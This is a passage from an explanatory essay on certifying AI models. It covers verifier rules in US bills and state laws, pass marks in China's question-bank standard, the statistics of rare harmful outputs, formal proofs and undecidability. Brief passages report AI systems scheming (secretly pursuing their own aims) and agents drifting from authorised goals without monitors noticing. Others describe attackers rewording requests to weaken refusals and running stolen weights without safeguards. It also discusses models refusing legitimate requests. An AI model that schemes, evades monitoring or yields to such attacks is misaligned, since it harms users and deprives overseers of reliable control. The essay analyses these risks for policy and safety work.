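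A provisional order could last up to 45 days. D could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding based on current facts. The order could be narrow, for example by banning one function or requiring a particular safeguard. Unless it provided otherwise, it would also cover modified copies of M and later models trained largely on M's outputs. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

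These strong powers apply only to a present or impending catastrophe. The bill would also make them the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on that ground. A model that V considered badly protected but not imminently dangerous could therefore stay on sale.

Obernolte drew the bill from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). On 16 September, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a committee vote and said it might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Guthrie called the bill a starting point that "needs work". If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

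### What California and Illinois have enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating verifiers. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, procedures and criteria, and report their findings to the legislature. Designated verifiers will report to the agency and the legislature every year.

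SB 813 began as a plan to certify AI models, according to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify models and applications and to withdraw the certificate from any that stopped meeting the organisations' requirements. A certificate would also have helped the developer in court. The summary of the final law mentions neither the certificates nor the legal benefit. It defines a verifier as a body that a state agency has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks and in choosing the methods for doing so.

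A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would give California its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

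Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It requires large AI companies to have a framework for reducing risks and to undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), written before the signing, describes the audits as covering the companies' safety practices. Like V's opinion, the audits therefore mainly assess the company.

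The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area, including outside audits, so it would probably override the Illinois requirement. Parts of SB 813 might survive because its summary lists duties for the agency and the verifiers but none for developers.

### Should verifiers compete?

One argument for having several verifiers is that they would make different mistakes, whereas a single body's tests would miss the same dangers in every model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment can bring a wider range of methods and expertise than a developer's internal review, with fewer conflicts of interest. Private firms can also hire specialists quickly and pay them more than a government agency could. If one verifier did bad work, the licensing agency could revoke its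 licence while the others kept working.

However, a developer would normally hire only one verifier, so its model would not benefit much from the variety among verifiers. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check the verifier's findings, and regular use of that power would make the argument for competition much stronger.

A developer might shop for a lenient verifier. EU law prevents carmakers from doing this, but nothing in the FRONTIER Act stops a developer from replacing its verifier after a harsh report, though the Under Secretary would still have received that report. Because there are so few very large developers, a verifier might have only one or two clients, and losing one could put it out of business. Even an honest verifier might therefore give a developer the benefit of the doubt. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that this worry is justified.

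The bill forbids a developer to make the annual auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, but it leaves the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Those rules could have the agency assign verifiers to developers, or require a developer to keep the same verifier for several years. Either would remove much of the verifier's reason to please the developer, although the developer would also lose some of its freedom to choose the most competent firm.

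There may also be too few experts. Many of the people who know how to examine frontier models work for the companies that make them, and a verifier must show its independence from that industry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". By the time the report appeared in November, one of its authors had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, which shows how people move between oversight and industry. The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to have expected a shortage, because the bill would require a yearly government study of how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

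More verifiers would not by themselves produce better tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Licensing can exclude incompetent firms, but the remaining firms would still lack a reliable test where none has been invented.

A single standards body, such as the one Demis Hassabis proposes, would prevent developers from shopping around for a verifier. Its approval would also be closer to a product certificate than V's opinion is, since each model would eventually have to pass. But industry funding could make the body too friendly to the companies it examined, and developers would have no other examiner to turn to if its tests were poor.

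During the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, a developer that expected a bad result could withhold its model from the examiners and release it anyway. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require a very large developer to give its verifier access.

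## What a pass mark on a test can establish

Under the FRONTIER Act, an American verifier would choose its own tests, and no score would decide the result. A Chinese safety standard for AI services does set scores. It specifies how many test questions a provider must write, how many to draw at random, and how many bad answers are allowed.

### China's question banks

The standard began as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy, and badly wrong answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The State Administration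 for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard with the same pass marks, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025.

The provider builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month:

| Question bank | Smallest bank | Smallest random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
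| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank is useful because a model that refused everything would get full marks on the second. The third bank's questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and beliefs, so a model cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive topic. For the first bank, people check one sample of answers and software checks another, and both must reach 90 per cent.

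The provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body. Under the 2024 document, it submits the report when it files its service with the authorities. If it did the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, for safety and for legal matters must sign the report. If the service misses a mark, the process can still continue, with the report concluding that the service "partially" meets the requirements and the provider explaining how it will address the shortfall.

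Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete this filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had done so, according to the internet regulator's notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026). The total at the end of 2025 was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Applications that only call a model already on file go through a lighter registration with a local office, and 955 had done so. They must display the model's name and either its filing number or their own registration number. A filing therefore works a little like a public certificate that other products using the model can rely on. The regulator's notice gives no scores and no count of failed applicants.

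### Luck near the pass mark

Suppose an examiner tests a chatbot using a very large bank of questions. The chatbot's true rate is the share of its answers that would be acceptable if it answered every question in the bank. The examiner doesn't know this rate, so she draws 1,000 questions at random and passes the chatbot if at least 900 of its answers are acceptable.

A chatbot with a true rate of 90 per cent scores 900 out of 1,000 on average, but a particular draw may include more or fewer of the questions it handles badly. The standard deviation, which measures this spread, is √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5 answers. The chatbot scores 900 or more, and so passes, on about half of all draws.

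At a true rate of 88 per cent, the average score is 880. The chatbot needs 20 more acceptable answers than it can expect, which is about two standard deviations, and it gets them about 3 per cent of the time. At 92 per cent it has 20 answers to spare and passes about 99 per cent of the time. For a true rate *p*, the exact chance of passing is the sum of the chances of every passing score *k*, from 900 to 1,000:

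> P(pass) = Σ (1,000 choose *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000 − *k*</sup>

| True rate | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions | Chance of passing with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Almost none |
| 89% | 17% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 51% |
| 91% | 88% | More than 99.9% |
| 92% | 99% | Almost certain |

A sample of 1,000 can distinguish good chatbots from bad ones to within a couple of percentage points, which is respectable for a cheap test. A larger sample narrows the range around the pass mark where chance can determine the result, but a chatbot whose true performance is exactly at the pass mark still has about an even chance of passing.

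The examiner would need to set the mark higher than 90 per cent to have good evidence that the chatbot's true rate is at least 90 per cent. Someone who hears that the chatbot passed may think she already has that evidence. If she wanted a chatbot with a true rate of 90 per cent to pass no more than one time in twenty, she would have to require 916 acceptable answers. But then a chatbot with a true rate of 91 per cent, which deserves to pass, would fail about three times in four. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to pass a chatbot that should fail or to fail one that should pass.

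Retakes make luck more important. The Chinese test method does not limit the number of attempts, and a chatbot with a true rate of 89 per cent is more likely than not to reach 900 at least once in four draws. A provider that tests its own service might not regard repeated attempts as cheating, especially if it made small improvements between them.

These figures assume that the bank is much larger than the sample. With the smallest bank the standard allows, the examiner would draw half the questions, and luck would matter less. If a chatbot with a true rate of 88 per cent always gave the same answer to the same question, it would then pass less than 1 per cent of the time. But the examiner would have learned about only 2,000 questions, all written by or for the provider.

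### Questions outside the bank

If the examiner draws questions at random, she can generalise from her sample to the bank, but not to the questions the public will ask. The bank consists largely of questions about risky subjects, so a model that scores 90 per cent probably gives bad answers to far fewer than one in ten ordinary questions, but she cannot work out how many fewer from the score.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that tests predict a program's reliability only if they are statistically representative of its real use. They pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Firm F could collect typical CVs to test the hiring tool T, but model M has no typical use to sample.

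An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The standard requires at least 50 questions on terrorism in the main bank. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on terrorism, a chatbot that answered those 50 badly and the rest well would have a true rate of 97.5 per cent and would pass easily.

The 2025 standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is good engineering, but if the provider draws the final test from the same questions, a high score may partly show that the model has learned them. The 2024 document also tells providers to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons, but it sets no questions or marks for any of these.

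Even for a question in the bank, a single answer reveals little, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its likeliest next word. Then they asked for 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness:

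| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the first set of answers, four of the five models would have comfortably met a 95 per cent mark, and the results would not have distinguished Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models may refuse more consistently than these. The researchers also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer a hundredfold or more.

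### No failures in a million trials

A pass mark of 90 per cent may be acceptable in a test for clumsy or biased answers, but an examiner testing whether a model will help with a nerve agent would hope to see no failures, however many times she tried.

Suppose she runs *n* independent trials and sees none. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. She wants the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

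> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05
>
> *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last line follows because ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were 3/*n*, about one in twenty tests of *n* trials would still show no failures.

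After a million clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore three in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 3,000 failures, and people query language models billions of times a day. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but the million trials cannot establish that. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 4.7 in a million.

The trials also have to be independent. If the examiner gets her million trials by asking 1,000 questions 1,000 times each, she learns a lot about those questions but very little about a dangerous one she left out.

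Software will then have to judge a million answers. If it catches only half of the harmful ones, a clean run supports a limit of six harmful answers in a million instead of three. If it always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, such as a recipe written as a poem, more trials will not reveal it. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, people will have to examine about 100 false alarms before they can call the run clean.

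### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target for critical equipment on airliners is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the target exactly would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

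By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure to support this target. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about 342 years. A developer can run copies of a language model in parallel, so it could finish three billion short trials far sooner, but it would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers.

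Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem either. In one set of records from a command and control system, the expected running time between failures rose from about 289 units after the 40th failure to about 1,054 after the 130th, while total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Once these are removed, each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

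A fix can also introduce a new fault. For a safety-critical program, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the program for a long time again. Retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour raises the same difficulty.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody had a way to show extreme reliability in systems that depend on complex software, even by combining tests with other evidence. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought the basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers still could not be sure that the test equipment was trustworthy or that the results were judged correctly. They also complained that readers credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be shown, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends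 on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it.

Aviation regulators certify software largely by checking how engineers specify, write and test it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the main aviation standard, DO-178. That presumably excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, because the flight-control software involved, MCAS, did what Boeing had designed it to do. Even so, the record suggests that careful development works. It doesn't show that any particular program fails less than once in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini object to treating good practice as proof of a specific failure rate. This approach is also hard to apply to AI, because an inspector can trace a line of flight software back to the requirement it serves but can't do this with a model's weights.

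When the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: deploy the system with limited confidence, don't deploy it, or openly set a lower target, at least at first. The last is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they think it is better than overstating the technical evidence.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. Newer methods use more information about the model and so need fewer trials.

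Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal signals as it runs, so that harmful answers become common. They collect answers from this version and reduce the weight of each one to match how rarely the original model would give it:

> weight of an answer = (its probability under the original model) ÷ (its probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version gives 300 harmful answers out of 500, and those 300 have an average weight of 1/6,000. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original model is then 300/500 × 1/6,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure this well. In the team's experiments, the method matched its results with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

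The examiner needs access to the model's internal workings and its exact probabilities, which an ordinary customer account would not give her. The unsafe version also has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If it almost never produces one kind, a modest sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of one request.

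Forecasting tries to get from the requests in a test to the far larger number that follows a release. Two requests may both get refusals in a test, although the model would answer one of them harmfully once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. A pass-or-fail score treats them alike. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these probabilities instead, mostly on Anthropic's models. They converted each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and looked at the highest scores. If *s* is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, then for large *n* the points lie close to a straight line:

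> ln(1/*n*) = *a* × *s* + *b*

The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the ten riskiest requests in a test and extended the line. With 1,000 requests, an examiner can see how dangerous the worst one in 100 and the worst one in 1,000 are, and use the line to forecast how dangerous the worst one in 100,000 would be.

When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble ahead, but a pass mark based on them would need a wide margin. If the limit were one in a million, a forecast of one in two million would be too close to it to be reassuring.

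The team checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, because generating billions of requests to check against would have cost too much. The method also assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test, so it would not have predicted what happens when customers start using a model for something new.

### A certificate with a published failure rate

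Levy and Perl propose a two-stage process for basing a legal certificate on statistical evidence. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs for which the system must meet it, ε. Then the developer calculates an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if this limit is no higher than δ. Anyone could repeat the test against the same two values.

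One example is a car's emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. A program called RoMA starts with a photograph that the system's neural network classifies correctly. It makes many altered copies, for instance with more glare, and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a bell curve, RoMA can calculate how often a wrong answer would outscore the right one, even if that never happened in the sample. A second program, gRoMA, repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for chance.

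On networks of 300 artificial neurons from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1 per cent from exact calculations, and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But its guarantee depends on the confidence values following a bell curve, and when researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the values often failed the check for this. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth in that experiment, but under the method's rules they could not support a formal certificate. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the check succeeds, for example by replacing words with others of similar meaning. They still list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

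The margin for chance creates another difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. To keep the error below a margin *t*, with a chance α that it is larger, the examiner needs this many inputs:

> *n* = ln(1/α) ÷ (2*t*<sup>2</sup>)

A margin of one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence requires about 23,000 inputs. In the braking example, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one in a billion. A margin that small would require about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> photographs, which would take a computer 73 years to process at a billion per second. They acknowledge that the inequality is very cautious, and they use the example to demonstrate the procedure, without measurements from a real car.

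The first stage is therefore the best part of the proposal. Before anyone runs a test, an authority would have to publish the failure rate it is willing to accept. The AI Act leaves that decision to each provider.

### What a proof would cover

A statistical test checks only a sample of inputs, so it leaves some chance that the true rate is worse than the limit. A formal proof removes that chance within a defined range by covering every input in it. For the collision-avoidance network, a proof could establish that the network never recommends a turn towards the other aircraft within a stated range of distances and speeds.

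Researchers have proved exact properties of such networks, but the work becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, according to Levy and Perl, and the prover needs the weights. Modern language models are enormously larger. There is also the matter of what to prove. "Never turns towards the other aircraft" translates into numbers, whereas nobody has a mathematical definition of "never helps a poisoner". (For programs in general, there are also questions about behaviour that no procedure can always answer.)

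Guarantees for parts of a system are more realistic. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) proposes applying control theory, the mathematics used in autopilots and chemical plants, to generative models. It divides a model into nested processes, from processing single words to interacting with the outside world. At each level, a controller would measure something about the model as it runs and correct it as needed. Amo Alonso and Pavone hope that a controller could govern a model nobody fully understands, just as an autopilot works without a complete theory of the air. They accept that the ability to guarantee a generative model's behaviour is still limited. A guarantee about the measured quantity would also be useful only to the extent that the quantity tracks real harm.

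It is easier to prove things about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. If an agent can pay bills only through a small program that rejects payments above €100, an engineer may be able to prove that no single payment will exceed €100, whatever the model outputs. The proof would not show that the payments go to the right people.

### Somebody who is looking for the failure

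All the statistical limits above assume that failures occur by chance. This is reasonable for glare on a braking system's camera, because the sun's position doesn't depend on the system's weaknesses. But people who want a model to misbehave study it and look for the inputs most likely to make it fail.

A combination lock with eight dials of 36 symbols each has about 2.8 trillion combinations, so a million random attempts would almost certainly fail to open it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right symbol, however, a thief who listens can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 288 attempts. The lock's failure rate of one in 2.8 trillion is correct for random attempts, but it doesn't measure how well the lock resists this thief.

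A language model can give attackers clues, because its refusal may become less firm after a small change in wording. The attacker can keep that change and try another. Someone who has downloaded the weights can read the model's exact output probabilities and automate the search. Once one person finds a wording that works, thousands of others can copy it, so a request that almost never appeared in the test may become common within days. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt their wording in this way, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate.

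Even without clues, an attacker can keep repeating a request. If it gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer in 30,000 tries. The 2024 Chinese document offers a partial remedy through measures such as suspending users who enter prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard keeps this approach but lets the provider choose the thresholds. Such limits can make a rare failure much harder to reach if the provider recognises the request and the attacker cannot open thousands of accounts, but they have no effect once the model's weights are public.

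An examiner can hire skilled people to search for failures, then report what they did. She might certify that ten specialists with full access to M spent 200 hours trying to get instructions for making a nerve agent and failed. That would be useful evidence, especially if the specialists had broken similar models before. But nobody can convert those 200 hours into a failure rate, and another specialist might succeed within a few hours.

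## Whether "safe" can be a yes-or-no answer for an open-ended system

An examiner can count how often a model helps with a nerve agent, because each answer either helps or doesn't. It is less clear that the model as a whole is either safe or unsafe. Critics of pass-or-fail certification argue that nobody can list everything a safe model would have to do, that a model's safety depends on where people use it, that risk comes in degrees, and that how much risk is acceptable depends on values. Some also cite proofs in computer science that no procedure can settle certain questions about programs. If these critics are right, better tests would not solve the problem.

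### The list that nobody can finish

If a tool has one task, such as matching a photograph against a police database of faces, somebody can count its errors. But two careful people may disagree about whether a general-purpose model has summarised a witness statement well. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that general-purpose AI "offers no settled standard of correctness" for open-ended outputs. A full set of requirements for a general-purpose model would need such a standard for summaries, computer code, medical explanations and everything else people ask for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that new tools or instructions can change what a system can do, so evidence about one configuration may not answer important questions about another.

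OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use inside the company, a model trained to work on long tasks failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. A certificate based on the earlier tests would not have covered these failures.

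However, a certificate based on an incomplete list is still meaningful, but it covers less. The list for cars is also incomplete, and authorities still use it. Some requirements apply whatever the use. For example, "M does not give an untrained person working instructions for a nerve agent" is either true or false, regardless of whether M's customer is a school or a bank.

The missing list does rule out calling a model M "safe" without qualification. The claim is coherent if it means that M never contributes to serious harm in any use, but it is then false of any useful model. For example, a model that can write good letters can also write one that cheats a pensioner.

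### The same email for two purposes

In the best-known argument about context, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email (*AI safety is not a model property*, 2024). It may mention a close deadline and include a link to open. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Most questions that a bioterrorist would ask are also about ordinary biology. A propagandist could ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

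*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two runs of an AI system leave identical records, but the system kept to its authorised goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the record must judge one run wrongly, because it has to give both the same verdict. For example, an agent has to update one service and uses an alias to reach it. If the alias secretly leads to a different service, everything the agent sees may look the same. More monitors reading the same record would not help, but an authenticated identity for the service would.

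*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a similar remedy for misuse. The same question can come from a virologist or a poisoner, so whatever rule a developer sets for refusals, the model will turn away some honest users and help some dangerous ones. The developer could instead verify who its users are or where they work. An examiner could then test whether the system gives certain answers only to verified users. That question has a yes-or-no answer, though it is about the system rather than M.

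Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example because the model cannot determine whether the person consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nude images, since the public loses much less from that than it would if the model refused all emails.

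The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that anyone who obtains a model's weights also obtains its dangerous abilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a thief could run stolen weights without the company's safeguards. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, responds directly to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, arguing that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. *Position* (2026), a paper on "capability control", argues that developers should put hard limits on what a model can do, partly by choosing its training data and altering its weights. It treats this goal as separate from alignment, which often depends on context and people's preferences.

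The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. M's ability to find an unknown flaw in a browser depends on M and on the tools and effort that somebody gives it. The danger of that ability depends on who has M and how quickly the browser's maker repairs flaws. An examiner can therefore usefully certify the model alone if it lacks the ability and nobody can easily add it. Otherwise she has to examine the system and the defences around it.

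Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to watch for new kinds of attack that models make possible, which requires testing what the models can do. Their essay dates from March 2024, more than two years before OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, and the case for examining the weights is stronger now.

### Lines on a slope

Suppose a regulator allows one harmful answer in 10,000. A model slightly below that rate passes and a model slightly above it fails, although nobody using them could notice the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about the computing-power thresholds in AI policy. They think policymakers settled on 10<sup>26</sup> operations "rather arbitrarily". The FRONTIER Act has since used the same number.

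But the decision whether to release M is usually a yes or a no. The same applies to training. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for successful behaviour) on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. That evidence comes in degrees, but OpenAI still has to decide whether to start the run. Executives who make such decisions apply a threshold even if they never publish it, and publishing it at least lets outsiders object. The exact threshold may be arbitrary, but there are good reasons to prefer a limit of one in a million to a limit of one in ten.

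A developer can partly release a model by restricting it to a few partners or switching off its most dangerous functions. Each of these is still a yes-or-no decision, so a certificate could give a separate verdict for each kind of access.

A more practical objection is that a pass-or-fail verdict discards information. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent, the model would go from a fail to a pass, but with a limit of 20 per cent it could have passed both times, and the verdict would not have shown this large improvement. The examiner can easily fix this by printing the measured rate beside the verdict.

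### Who accepts the risk

A nuclear power station always carries some risk of a leak. Safety engineers use the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after all the precautions, and the "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Measurement cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

Which harms count is also a choice. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, discuss an influential proposal that covers only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether giving an AI system a badly specified goal is a hazard only if the consequences could be that large, and who decides this.

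Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity does not remove the need for judgement. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, the result is infinite for any probability above zero. A safeguard that cut the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million would leave the result unchanged, and no model with any such risk could pass. Feakins and colleagues turn instead to the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this rule, whoever is responsible for the risk may stop adding precautions when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, but somebody still has to judge what is grossly disproportionate.

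However, somebody can decide what is acceptable before the test, as with the limit on the kettle's electric current or the failure rate that Levy and Perl want a public authority to set. "Acceptable" on a certificate would then mean "below the authority's limit", which is either true or false.

The value judgement therefore doesn't prevent a yes-or-no answer, but the public has good reason to ask who made that judgement. Under a company's own framework, the developer is the risk owner, although much of the risk falls on people who have never used its products. Feakins and colleagues think regulators, users and developers should all take part in the decision. Li and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether the standard is legitimate.

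### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that ran the checker on itself, then ran forever if the checker predicted it would stop and stopped if the checker predicted it would run forever.

Li and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about certifying AI. They call a system *S* safe if it keeps its authorised goal at every future step:

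> Safe(*S*) ⇔ for every step *t* ≥ 0, drift(*S*, *t*) = 0

"Drift" is zero while the system pursues the authorised goal and one when it pursues another. According to the theorem, no procedure can finish on every system in certain broad classes and always answer correctly whether the system is safe in this sense. The proof shows that such a procedure would solve Turing's problem:

1. Take any program *P* and any input *x*.
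2. Build a system *S* that starts with the authorised goal and, at each step of its own work, also simulates one instruction of *P* running on *x*.
3. Make *S* switch permanently to a different goal if the simulated program ever stops.
4. *S* is now safe if *P* runs forever on *x*, and unsafe if *P* stops.
5. A certifier that always judged *S* correctly would therefore reveal whether *P* stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every *P* and *x*.

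The proof is sound, and it also applies to a committee of automated certifiers, because a single program could run the whole committee. But the theorem is about a certifier that handles every system in the class, covers an unlimited future and never returns "unknown", and a useful certifier doesn't have to meet any of these conditions.

If the certificate covers only the first 1,000 steps, the examiner can simulate them and look, at least when the system is deterministic and its environment fixed. For real agents she would have to work with probabilities, and these can deteriorate quickly. Suppose an agent gets each step right with a probability of at least 0.95, provided that all the earlier steps were right. The guaranteed chance that *n* steps are all right is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 51 per cent for 13 steps but only 0.6 per cent for 100. If a target τ is set for each stretch of work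 between outside checks, the longest stretch that meets it is

> *L* = ln τ ÷ ln *p*, rounded down

where *p* is the chance of getting one step right. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, *L* is 13. If each check corrects at least 99 per cent of the faulty stretches and never spoils a good one, the chance that any check in a 100-step task leaves an error is at most 3.8 per cent. A certificate for an agent could reasonably state how long the agent may work and how often somebody must check it.

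A language model by itself is also finite. Its weights are fixed and its input length is limited, so in principle an examiner could try every input. With 100,000 possible word fragments and inputs up to 100,000 fragments long, the number of inputs would have about 500,000 digits. That is far too many to test, but it does not make the question undecidable. An agent that keeps notes in files and runs for months is closer to the systems in the theorem.

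The examiner can also restrict which kinds of system she certifies. For example, a program that ignores its input and always prints "No" is easy to prove harmless. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but notes that people can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. It would also require every system to stop after finitely many steps. This is a reasonable way to design a new kind of AI, but it would not help with M, whose weights came from training and not from proven parts.

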